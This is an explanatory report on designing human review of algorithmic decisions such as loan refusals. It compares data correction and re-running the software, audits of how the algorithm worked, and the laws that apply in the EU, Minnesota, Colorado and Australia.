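# Designing human review of algorithmic decisions: what is reviewed, whether a new decision is made, and which rules and information apply

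## What a human review of an algorithmic decision has to settle

In a human review of an algorithmic decision, a person re-examines a decision that software has made about someone. Lenders use software to grant or refuse credit, welfare agencies use it to calculate payments and raise debts, and social media platforms use it to take down posts. A decision counts as algorithmic whether the software issues it alone or an employee signs it based largely on the software's score. The person the decision concerns is the decision subject.

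A review usually starts when the person subject to the decision asks for one. European data protection law has given people a right to a review in certain cases since 2018, and many AI ethics guidelines from governments and companies recommend something similar. Most of these texts don't specify whether the reviewer should look for mistakes in the file, examine the software, or set the first decision aside and decide the case again, although a refused applicant's chances can depend on which of these the reviewer does.

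### From data to decision

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a loan. The lender's software gathers data about her, and a statistical model calculates a score of 575 from the data. The lender approves applicants who score 600 or more, so it refuses her. Her file lists three missed payments, but one of them belongs to someone else with the same name. She has also just started a permanent job, which the data don't include.

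Her refusal came at the end of a chain, and a reviewer could enter at any link.

| Link | In this application | What a reviewer could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Three missed payments, no entry for the new job | Whether the entries are true, complete and about her |
| Model or coded rules | The formula that turns the file into a score | Whether it ran as designed, and whether the design is sound |
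| Output | 575 | Whether this score follows from these data |
| Cut-off (the score at which the outcome changes) | 600 | Whether the line is in the right place, and whether it binds in her case |
| Decision | Refusal | Whether the lender should give her the loan |

Some organisations write their decision rules by hand. A benefits agency might code a rule that ends a payment when income exceeds a fixed amount. Others use machine learning, in which a program derives the formula from past cases, such as earlier borrowers who did or did not repay. Those past cases may be a poor guide to new ones. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) therefore lists the training data and the process of deriving the model among the things a person might want to contest, along with the inputs, the output and the decision rules. A fault in the training data is likely to be a systemic error,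 affecting many people in the same way, and an applicant would struggle to detect it from her own refusal letter.

She may also be unable to examine a link. The same researchers describe how the Houston school district dismissed teachers based on EVAAS, a statistical method for predicting pupils' academic growth. The company behind it withheld the source code and methodology as trade secrets. The teachers and their union argued successfully in court that, without this information, they had no meaningful way to challenge the dismissals.

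Which link the reviewer examines matters because the faults differ in kind. The namesake's payment is a mistake of fact. The missing job is harder to classify, because every entry in the file could be accurate even though the job is absent. A third kind of complaint is about an algorithm that did exactly what its designers intended. Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne magazine, raised the question of what grounds anyone would have to contest such a result, and discussed the exam grades of 2020. Pupils could not sit exams in person that year, so the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set final-year grades. Ofqual dropped those grades after protests, amid concerns about socioeconomic discrimination, and critics complained that students had no process for appealing. Even with an appeal process, a reviewer who could only correct the data could have done little for students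 who objected to the method.

### The right to a review in European law

The best-known right to a review is in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data, to at least let the person obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", "express his or her point of view" and "contest the decision". A law that authorises the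 automated decision must provide its own suitable safeguards.

Article 22 does not specify whether the person who intervenes should correct the data, question the model or make her own decision about the loan. It also does not specify whether contesting a decision leads to the same procedure as asking for human intervention, and it sets no test for when the first decision should be overturned.

Regulators have added a little detail, mainly in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The Working Party was then the EU's independent advisory body on data protection. According to a summary by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that produced data protection guidance for researchers, the reviewer needs the authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything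 the decision subject adds. The guidelines do not have the force of the regulation itself. The lender's reviewer can learn from them what to read, but not whether she is looking for a mistake or deciding on the loan.

Article 22 still has its 2016 wording, although the European Commission has proposed changing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appears to have dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states have agreed their negotiating position on the package, but talks with the European Parliament will not begin until Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

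### Before the decision or after it

A person can take part in an algorithmic decision while it is being made or review it afterwards. A loan officer who weighs an algorithm's score before deciding is helping to make the decision. A reviewer examines a decision that already exists, usually after somebody has objected to it. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls the first "human involvement" and the second "human intervention".

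Courts and legislators sometimes require a human to take part in the original decision, as the loan officer does, without requiring a later review. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that an algorithm's risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, interprets the ruling as requiring a human judge to remain involved in the decision. The ruling applies to the original decision and does not add a review afterwards.

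Under the GDPR, human involvement before a decision can remove the right to human review afterwards. Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a lender has an employee meaningfully weigh every score before refusing an application, Article 22 does not apply to the refusal, and the applicant loses the right to human intervention under it. Whether this leaves her better off depends on how carefully the employee weighs the scores, which she has little means of finding out.

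The EU has since adopted a wider rule for consumer loans. Article 18(8) of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee takes part in the decision. The borrower may ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rules have applied since 20 November 2026. They also cover more borrowers than the previous rules did. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) notes that the old lower limit of 200 euros no longer applies and that certain interest-free and deferred-payment arrangements are now included.

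Like the GDPR, Article 18 leaves open how the lender should carry out the review. The timing is also slightly unclear, because the directive's text concerns a review of a decision on the loan, whereas *Consumer Protection in Financial Services*, a European Commission web page summarising the rules, describes a right to human intervention "during the assessment process".

### What 65 submissions took a review to be

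If legislators have not described the review, the organisations that will have to run it might have a clearer idea. In April and May 2019, the Australian government consulted on an ethics framework for AI with eight voluntary principles. One of them, contestability, was that people affected by an algorithm must have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) studied the responses in *Conceptualising Contestability*. They knew of no earlier framework that treated contestability as a separate principle. The government received more than 130 written submissions and published 116. Lyons read all 116, and the team analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or a related term.

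Submissions came from universities, professional bodies, community organisations, individuals and companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the National Australia Bank. Most were from academia and the private sector. Lyons and colleagues caution that the sample does not represent the public, and especially not the vulnerable groups that algorithmic decisions often affect most severely. The submissions are better evidence of what those who would run reviews expect than of what the people subject to the decisions want.

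Most of them expected to carry over the review methods that lawmakers and institutions had built for human decisions. The Law Council of Australia set out one route for government decisions, from internal review to an independent regulator and then the courts, and a shorter one for companies, from internal dispute resolution to a regulator. The National Australia Bank wanted no distinction between decisions made with AI and decisions made by people. The radiologists' professional college thought patients should keep using the health ombudsman and the existing regulator of practitioners.

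A few submissions departed from this. Deakin University thought people might need new institutions to challenge an algorithm's design, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, wanted due process built into the systems. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, argued that the right to human review should apply even when a person made the final decision with AI assistance, which would close the gap Article 22 leaves.

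Lyons and colleagues doubted that existing review methods would suit algorithmic decisions, because those methods were designed to address human error and prejudice, and an opaque model poses other problems. They also considered why so many respondents chose the familiar route. It may be the best one, or people may prefer what they already know or be unable to imagine an alternative. The submissions cannot show which explanation is right, and a consultation on eight principles was perhaps unlikely to produce a detailed design for one of them.

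### Reasons for a human reviewer, and doubts

Several of the submissions insisted that the reviewer be a person. The usual reasons are accuracy, dignity and accountability. A person may catch an error that the software cannot detect in itself. People have more control over their lives when they can challenge the decisions that shape them. An organisation that has to answer a challenge finds it harder to blame its software. A case that Huq retells from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil shows the appeal of human review. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

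But human reviewers have prejudices of their own, and they tire. The National Australia Bank warned that a person who remakes a contested decision may not reach the same result each time, and Adobe warned that internal review could burden small businesses. Software can also produce decisions faster than any team can review them. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, published a report on human oversight of automated decisions. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) highlights the flawed assumptions that the supervisor found to be common.

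A review also happens only when someone asks for one. Under Australia's robo-debt scheme, the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and raised debts automatically. Lyons and colleagues recount that an appeals tribunal overturned some of the debts because of faults in the system, but the government kept using it. It did not concede that the scheme was unlawful until after a class action, and many people who received debt notices had never contested them.

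Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, goes further than these practical doubts and rejects a general right to a human decision. He confines the argument to state decisions about benefits and coercion that a machine could feasibly make, which are high-volume decisions with enough past data to predict from, such as those on welfare and bail. He considers four possible grounds for the right and concludes that none supports it in general. The first is that people might decide more accurately across the population as a whole. The second is that the person affected has an interest in taking part and hearing reasons. The third is that machine decisions might be objectionable in themselves, because they involve no individual consideration or reasoned judgment. The fourth is that they might do wider damage, particularly by shifting social power.

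Huq illustrates the accuracy problem with Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city gave up an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes, and the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate. He also argues that human and machine decisions are less distinct than they look, and that a claim to a human decision is therefore a claim about *when* a person takes part. He would keep machines away from ethical judgments and from cases where nothing measurable tracks what matters. In other cases, he would give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is well calibrated if the rates it predicts match the rates that occur. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality.

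His argument is strongest against having a person decide in place of the machine from the start. Asking for a person to review the decision afterwards is a more modest request, and it makes sense even when the model is good, because a model that predicts repayment well across a hundred thousand borrowers can still receive one file with a stranger's missed payment in it. Catherine Taylor had this kind of problem. But the Flint example is still relevant to any review in which the reviewer replaces the model's prediction with her own, because she then has to predict better than the model did, at least in the cases that reach her.

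### The questions left to the decision-maker

A case for human review depends on what the reviewer does. Lyons and colleagues say that a reviewer can clearly check the input data. They ask whether she should also check how the algorithm functioned, or whether there should be a completely new decision, made "with an independent system". If the decision is new, they ask which rules she should follow and whether she may rely on the information used in the algorithmic decision. They call these policy decisions and leave them to the decision-maker.

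In the loan application, the reviewer's work depends on the answers. If she checks the data, she must find out whether removing the namesake's payment would raise the score by the missing 25 points. If she checks the model, she may want to know how heavily it counts a missed payment and why. If she decides afresh, she needs to know whether the cut-off of 600 still binds her, whether she may read the new employment contract, and whether she should see the score of 575 while deciding.

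Unless a regulator or a court steps in, the lender settles all this, including how thoroughly its own refusals are reviewed, and it has an interest in the result. Margot Kaminski, a law professor quoted by Lyons and colleagues, questions whether a company whose interests do not always align with its users' can provide adequate process and fair results.

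## Checking the data that went into the decision

In the narrowest kind of human review, the reviewer checks only whether the data about the person were right. She corrects any wrong entries and has the software decide again, without changing the algorithm, its rules or the cut-off. This is a form of error correction because the decision changes only if someone finds a specific mistake in it. Minnesota has had a law based on this model since 2025, and a Colorado law with a similar right takes effect in January 2027.

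### Correct and re-run

A complete review of this kind runs as follows:

1. The organisation shows the decision subject the data it used about her.
2. She tells it which entries she disputes and why.
3. A reviewer checks those entries against documents, or with whoever supplied them.
4. The reviewer corrects the entries that turn out to be wrong.
5. The software runs again on the corrected file.
6. The organisation sends her the new result.

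A person is needed only to check and correct the data. The software then makes the second decision the same way it made the first, so someone who asks for a human to review her refusal may get a clerk who checks only one line of her file.

If a lender tells an applicant only that it considered her "payment history", she won't find out that one of the missed payments belongs to a stranger. She needs to see the entry, with a date, an account and the name of the supplier. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed detailed requirements of this kind in *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a first draft of the rules for the state's new law. On request, a business would have to hand over every specific piece of personal data it used, without incomprehensible internal codes. It would also have to name each source, including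 the original source of any data obtained through a broker.

If the lender has updated its model since the refusal, the score from a re-run reflects both the correction and the update, and the borrower can't tell which one changed it. The lender must also choose whether to use her file as it stood on the day of the refusal, with the one entry fixed, or as it stands today. A borrower who has since missed another payment would do worse on today's file. The statutes in Minnesota and Colorado leave that choice open. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does make the original calculation easier to repeat, because it requires businesses to keep compliance records for at least three years, and these may include the software version.

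Suppose the woman whose lender refused her at 575 goes through all six steps. She asks for her data, finds the namesake's missed payment and disputes it. The reviewer confirms that the account isn't hers and deletes the entry. The software runs again, and her score rises 17 points to 592. The refusal stands even though her data are now correct, because she is still eight points short of the cut-off.

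The reviewer has done her job properly. The two missed payments left in the file are the borrower's, and the software has applied the same formula and cut-off to the borrower as to everyone else. If the deleted entry had been worth 25 points, an identical review would have ended in a loan. The borrower will know how close she is if the lender tells her that it removed the entry, that her score is now 592 and that it lends from 600, but if it only confirms the refusal, she can't tell whether anyone looked at her file.

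Her result would not be unusual. In a study the Federal Trade Commission reported to the US Congress in 2012, 1,001 consumers checked their credit reports and disputed the errors they found. About one in five got an error corrected, but only slightly more than one in ten saw a score change, and about one in twenty saw a score change by more than 25 points. The study measured scores, not loan decisions, and a few points are enough for someone just under a cut-off. But most corrections were too small to help an applicant who had missed the cut-off by 25 points.

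### Four kinds of faulty input

A record used in a decision may be accurate but belong to someone else, such as a person with the same name. These errors usually start when software matches records on too little information. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance after a background check that contained such an error. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which reached the US Supreme Court, the credit bureau TransUnion had compared only consumers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing the resulting alert, and the class in the lawsuit had 8,185 members. This kind of error is often easy to prove, since a date of birth may be enough. But correcting one file leaves the matching rule in place, and the rule will go on flagging other people.

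An entry can also concern the right person but have the wrong value, such as an income with a missing digit or a payment that the bank recorded in the wrong month. Data-only review handles these errors best, because a payslip or bank statement usually shows the correct value and the reviewer needs little judgment.

Out-of-date values are harder to check because they were once correct. A file may still show a debt that the borrower has since paid off. If the reviewer asks the original creditor and the creditor hasn't updated its records, it will confirm the old entry. The reviewer has to check what is true now, or was true on the day of the decision, and a match between two databases doesn't establish either.

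The hardest fault to correct is an inference that the software treats as a fact. In Australia's robo-debt scheme, the government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. For a casual worker who had earned everything in four months, most of the fortnightly figures were false. A reviewer who checked the tax record would have found no error, because the annual figure was accurate.

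When an inference is a prediction, a reviewer can check only the facts it was based on. People could disprove Robo-debt's averages with old payslips, but no document can show that a tenant is unlikely to damage a flat. The Colorado draft would require businesses to disclose the underlying facts when an inference was a principal reason for a refusal. In one of its examples, an employer's software infers an applicant's socioeconomic status from his work history and location. With those facts disclosed, the applicant could correct a wrong address, but he would have more trouble disputing an inference drawn from the correct one.

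Scores make it even harder to distinguish fact from inference, because companies often use scores that other companies calculated. For example, a bureau calculates a credit score, and a landlord's or lender's software then treats it as a fact about the person. To change the score, the person has to dispute the entries behind it with the bureau.

### Three laws built on correction

Americans have had this kind of procedure for credit reports since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them which bureau supplied it and that they may dispute its contents. The bureau must then investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, and must contact the company that supplied the disputed entry. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. The rule on unverified entries helps people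 who have no documents of their own, because the bureau must correct or delete an entry if the supplier's silence leaves it unverified.

However, the act's dispute procedure does not require the lender to reconsider its decision after the bureau corrects the file. The borrower can ask the bureau to notify recent recipients of the report, and she can apply again.

Minnesota's privacy act goes further. Its section on individual rights, *Consumer Personal Data Rights* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), took effect on 31 July 2025 and covers profiling that a company uses for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The person may question the result, learn the reason for it, and review the data used. If the data were inaccurate, she has a right to have them corrected and "the profiling decision reevaluated based upon the corrected data". Where feasible, the company must also tell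 her what she could have done to get a different decision, and what she could do to get one in future. This advice might help the borrower at 592 more than the correction would.

The Minnesota right has some gaps. The legislature did not specify who determines whether the data were inaccurate. The company decides first, since it receives both the request and any appeal against its own refusal to act, but a person whose appeal fails can complain to the state's attorney general. The law does not require a human to carry out the re-evaluation. The company need not reveal trade secrets, and it must not disclose certain identifiers, including Social Security and financial account numbers. This ban protects against identity theft, but it can also prevent a person from seeing the number that caused their file to be merged with someone else's.

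People also need to know which right to invoke. The Minnesota Attorney General's *MCDPA Template Letter sub c*, a form for requesting corrections, has spaces for the person's details and the changes she wants. It cites the general right to correct data in paragraph (c), but the right to have a decision re-evaluated is in paragraph (g). A borrower who sends only this form could have her data corrected and still not have the refusal changed. The act also exempts banks and credit unions, so many refused borrowers can't use either paragraph.

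Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in fields such as lending, housing, employment and insurance. After an adverse outcome, the business must on request explain how to obtain the personal data it used and how to correct data that are "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, notes that the financial-data exceptions in the state's general privacy law do not exempt lenders from the correction right.

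The same blog notes that the right does not extend to opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations, an exclusion that appears in the enacted text at section 6-1-1705(1)(c). The borrower can have the namesake's payment removed, but she can't demand that the lender correct the 575 score itself. Under the August draft she would at least see the score, because the personal data that a business must disclose include scores, predictions and other inferences about her. An inference such as "low socioeconomic status" is harder to classify, because the business could call it a prediction and refuse to correct it, while the applicant could call it a false statement about him.

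The act separately offers human review and "reconsideration" of the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable, but does not define "reconsideration." The Colorado Department of Law's August draft defines it, when data has been corrected, as performing the decision-making process again. Under the draft, if the business got an entry from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's own word is enough to establish that the entry is wrong. The business would also have to suspend the adverse outcome, where possible, while it corrects the data. This could let a tenant facing the end of a lease stay in her home, but it would do little for someone who was refused a loan.

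| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Minnesota's privacy act | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who corrects the data | The credit bureau | The company that controls the data | The business that used the software |
| Usual time limit | 30 days | 45 days, with one extension of 45 | 45 days in the August draft rules |
| New decision on corrected data | No duty on the lender | Yes | Yes, in the August draft rules |
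| Notable limits | Corrects the report, not the loan decision | Banks and credit unions exempt | No correction of opinions, predictions or scores |

Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some commenters at a hearing on the draft rules on 26 October asked for more flexibility in correcting information and re-running decisions. The department adopted final rules on 19 November, and National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists access to data and correction among the rights they implement. Nobody can yet say how well the system works. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the act, and that a court hearing a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has barred him from doing so until 14 days after it rules on the company's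 motion to block the law. The company may not have decided to file that motion.

### The case for stopping at the data

Data-only review is cheap because a clerk can compare a payment record with a bank statement in minutes, and rerunning the model on one file costs almost nothing. The reviewer doesn't need to understand statistics or have the authority to lend money.

It also treats people alike. Two borrowers with the same corrected file get the same score and the same answer, whichever clerk handles it. This matters particularly to lenders because US law forbids them to treat applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics, and a loan officer who can forgive an eight-point shortfall may forgive it more readily for some groups than for others. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor calls human review of consumer lending decisions commercially unworkable and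 counterproductive for fair lending. Its authors defend lenders for a living, and a formula can discriminate too, but giving loan officers discretion does create a risk of discrimination.

Finally, the organisation can let someone check her data without showing her the formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted a version of this arrangement in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which also limited how far judges may rely on risk scores. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after reading a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The developer treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he could not test the scores' accuracy.

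The court rejected Loomis's argument. It acknowledged that he could not examine how the algorithm calculated risk. But the scores drew on his own answers to questions and on public records of his criminal history, and he had been able to verify that the questions and answers in the report were accurate. He could also dispute the scores and give the judge other information. The court added safeguards, including written warnings to judges about the tool's limitations, so its decision did not rest solely on his chance to check the inputs.

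This protection was still limited, because Loomis could confirm that each answer was true but couldn't find out how much each one counted. If he had found a mistake, he would have needed a re-run with the corrected answer to learn whether it mattered. A re-run can partly make up for a secret formula, because the change in the score shows the effect of the error without revealing the weights. The person still has to trust the organisation to run it properly.

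### When one correction changes other people's scores

A re-run is cheap only if the software scores each file separately. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal court quoted the district's explanation to teachers that it couldn't recalculate their scores individually because changing one teacher's information would mean repeating the analysis for the entire district. The district said it would have to pay for the analysis again, and the new run could change every other teacher's report.

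The judge was troubled that the district had put cost ahead of accuracy, but more troubled by what he called the system's "house-of-cards fragility". If one teacher's wrong score could alter everyone else's, no teacher could be sure of her own score without access to the data behind all of them. Being able to check one's own inputs had counted in Wisconsin's favour a year earlier, but it wasn't enough in Houston. The court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial but rejected some of their other claims, and the two sides settled later that year.

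The same difficulty arises whenever an algorithm ranks people for a limited number of places. In one example in the Colorado draft, an employer's software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If a rejected applicant corrects her file and moves up to ninth place, somebody else drops to eleventh, perhaps after being invited. The employer could solve this by interviewing 11 people. A school district that dismisses its lowest-rated teachers has no equally easy solution, and a teacher whose rating falls because of a colleague's correction would presumably want a review too. An organisation that offers correct-and-re-run for scores like these has to decide in advance whether a correction can count against people who never asked for one.

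England's exam grades in 2020 also depended on teachers' rankings of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model then allocated grades, largely according to how the school's pupils had done in earlier years. The original appeal rules were mainly about data and process. A school could appeal if it had submitted the wrong information, or if the exam board had used the wrong data or made a mistake in applying the procedure. Pupils could not appeal on their own. Shortly before the results came out, Ofqual also let schools argue that their past results were a poor guide to the current year's pupils, for example after a major change at the school.

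Almost 40 per cent of the A-level grades the model produced were lower than those the teachers had proposed. For most of the pupils concerned, the school's past results and their own place in the ranking were accurate, so there was nothing to correct. Their complaint was that other people's results from earlier years had held down their grades. The government and Ofqual eventually gave pupils their teachers' grades unless the model's were higher.

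### Accurate data and a wrong decision

The exam pupils faced a rule they thought unfair, and a faulty model poses a similar problem for the borrower. If the lender's formula gives far too much weight to missed payments, her score of 592 is correctly calculated from accurate data but is a poor guide to whether she'll repay. The reviewer would have to examine the algorithm to find this out.

Missing facts, such as the borrower's new job, are less clear-cut. If the lender's form has a field for employment and still lists her as unemployed, a reviewer can correct the outdated entry and run the model again. If the model doesn't use employment, there is no entry to correct, and running it again won't make her new job count. Whether her strongest point counts as a data error therefore depends on the software's design, which she probably can't see.

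A worked example in the August draft illustrates this problem. A landlord's software counts a tenant's past breaches of her rental agreement and predicts that she won't pay her rent, so the landlord decides not to renew the lease. She obtains her data and finds that it omits an investigation that cleared her of some of the breaches. The department treated the investigation as important information that the system lacked, rather than treating the record as out of date, correcting it and re-running the software. It reasoned that a re-run would not help because the software would still have no way of taking the investigation into account. The reviewer must read the tenant's evidence herself and consider whether it changes the outcome.

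In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at other evidence. The borrower with 592 points would get the same answer unless she told the reviewer about her job.

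## Checking how the algorithm worked

The shop's reviewer confirmed the refusal after checking that the system had worked properly. That can mean that the software followed its instructions exactly, that the instructions were lawful and sensible, or that they suited this particular customer. A refusal can pass one of these tests and fail another, and few reviewers are equipped to carry out all three.

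| Question | What a reviewer would examine | Who can usually answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software run as specified? | The version used, the data it received, each step of the calculation | An engineer, or a trained clerk if the rules are simple |
| Is the specification lawful and sound? | The rules, the factors and their weights, the training data, the cut-off, error rates across many cases | Lawyers and statisticians, together with whoever sets the policy |
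| Does it suit this person's case? | Her circumstances, compared with what the software takes into account | A caseworker or loan officer who knows the field |

Someone can check whether the software ran as specified by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Suppose a technician at the lender typed 620 as the cut-off instead of 600 while installing an update. An applicant with a score of 610 would be refused by mistake, and a comparison with the lender's written policy would reveal the error. This check is less clear for machine learning, because nobody wrote the formula in advance. An engineer can confirm that the model in use is the one the lender tested and approved, and that it gives the same score for the same file, but this doesn't establish that the score is a good one.

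The algorithm's instructions may be wrong. Justice Perry warns in the Federal Court of Australia's *iDecide* that mistakes in translating complex laws into code can cause wrong decisions on a wide scale if nobody detects them. Robo-debt's averaging rule was unlawful even when the software applied it correctly. A lawyer can compare a coded rule with the statute, and a statistician can test whether a score predicts what it is supposed to. Ordinary reviewers seldom have these skills, or the authority to change a model that the organisation applies to thousands of other people. They can report the problem, but a report doesn't change the refusal they are reviewing unless they also have the power to set it aside.

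Even a lawful and generally accurate formula can work poorly for a particular person. For example, a model trained on borrowers with long credit histories may be inaccurate for someone who moved to the country last year. A loan officer who has dealt with recent arrivals can notice this without reading any code.

### The records a reviewer needs

An engineer who wants to repeat the borrower's refusal needs to know what happened on the day. The lender should have kept:

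- the version of the software and of the model;
- the inputs as the software received them, because another program may have altered an entry on the way in;
- the intermediate steps, such as a risk category or a partial score, which help to show where a calculation went wrong;
- the cut-off in force at the time, and any rule that overrode it;
- the human actions, including who typed in data, what the software displayed to them, and whether they approved or changed the output.

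These records cover the moment of decision, but many faults start earlier. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose keeping records of the whole process, which they divide into four stages. Commissioning covers the reasons for using software, the assessment of its likely effects and its purchase. Model building runs from collecting data to testing the finished model. Decision-making includes installing the system, using it and acting on its results. Investigation covers audits and disclosing information to outsiders.

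Cobbe and colleagues take this approach from English administrative law, under which judges review decisions by public bodies. The judges usually examine how an official made a decision rather than whether it was right. They ask whether she considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, whether she appeared biased, and whether she made the decision herself rather than delegating it. A reviewer can ask some of the same questions about software without understanding its mathematics. For example, to find out whether an irrelevant factor influenced a score, she can start with the list of factors the designers chose. Cobbe and colleagues want as much of a company's decision-making process to be open to review as a public body's, but they don't propose holding companies to the same legal standards.

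The breadth could matter to the borrower with the new job. While preparing the data, before they train the model, developers have to decide how the program should treat a blank field. If the lender's developers had counted a blank employment field as unemployment, a record from the model-building stage would show that. A reviewer who looked only at the finished model might see that unemployment had lowered the score but never learn that the applicant hadn't reported being unemployed.

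The records have to show what people and software actually did, because daily practice often departs from the manual. A lender's procedures may require an employee to spend ten minutes reviewing each refusal, while the system log shows that she approved forty refusals in an hour. Cobbe and colleagues point out that organisations sometimes lack such records because nobody thought to keep them. They also advise against recording everything. A reviewer can miss the important entry among thousands, and a detailed log of decisions about people is a privacy risk.

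### When the remedy depends on a malfunction

Australia's migration law contains a remedy for decisions by faulty software. The Department of Home Affairs confirmed to The Koala News that it has used computer-assisted processing in its visa system for more than 20 years (*Home Affairs confirms computer-assisted processing used in student visa system*). Section 495A of the *Migration Act 1958* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) allows the minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, which the law then treats as the minister's own.

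Under section 495B, the minister may replace such a decision if an official certificate covering both the program and the decision states that the program "was not functioning correctly". The new decision must be one the minister could have made under the same provision as the old one, and it must be more favourable to the applicant. The minister has no duty to consider using this power, even if the applicant asks.

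Under section 271(5), in the June 2026 version of the act on the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), a program is "functioning correctly" only if its outcomes comply with the act and its regulations and would have been valid if the minister had reached them without the program. A program that ran exactly as coded would therefore fail the test if the code applied an unlawful rule.

Getting someone to apply the test is difficult. An officer signs the certificate, so the government certifies its own software. In court or tribunal proceedings, the certificate is prima facie evidence, meaning it stands unless someone produces evidence against it. To challenge a certificate that the program worked, an applicant would need records that only the department is likely to hold.

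The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a recent case in which an agency was reluctant to check how its algorithm had worked. A man referred to as Mr D was living in Australia on a bridging visa while he sought protection. One division of a tribunal sent his protection application back to the department for reconsideration. Another division then found that it had no jurisdiction over him because the application had already gone back. The department recorded only the lack of jurisdiction, and that entry triggered the automatic cancellation of his bridging visa in October 2023, under a regulation for people who had not properly applied for review.

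Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. The department told Mr D to apply for a new visa, rejected his next two applications, and told him that it couldn't review a decision it had already made. His employer had suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months. The ombudsman found that the cancellation was unlawful, and that the department had all the information it needed to discover this but did not check.

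The software might well have passed if the only test had been whether it ran as coded, because the regulation did call for cancellation in the situation the entry described. The act defines correct functioning more widely, so an unlawful outcome suggests that the program was not functioning correctly. But that definition would have helped Mr D only if the cancellation counted as a computer-made decision under section 495A, an officer had certified the fault and the minister had chosen to act. The Commonwealth Ombudsman takes a simpler approach and asks agencies to check an automated output whenever someone raises a serious question about it.

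The software produced the borrower's 592 as designed, so a malfunction test wouldn't help her. No law obliges the lender to give her a loan, so the refusal is probably lawful and the Australian definition wouldn't help her either. A reviewer who may act only on a malfunction must reject any complaint about the missing job or the weight given to the missed payments, even if the reviewer agrees with it.

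### Why one file cannot reveal unequal error rates

Some faults can't be seen in any single case. Suppose the lender tests its model on 2,000 people it lent to before it started using software, so it knows who repaid. Half belong to group A and half to group B, which might be ethnic groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model would have approved | 800 | 600 |
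| Of these, repaid | 720 | 540 |
| Model would have refused | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, repaid | 80 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers refused | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 700 (23%) |

A reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be refused as a reliable borrower in group A. A reviewer who receives one refused application from group B can't see this difference. Her file contains accurate data, a correct calculation and a score below the cut-off. She doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid. Even if she knew that the applicant would have, she would have found only one mistaken refusal, and the model makes those in both groups.

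Even if she could look at the files of ten reliable borrowers from each group, there would still be about a three in ten chance that group B's ten included no more refusals than group A's. With the full 2,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference in refusals. The lender can run this test only because it once lent to people whom the model would have refused. After it starts following the model, it no longer learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid.

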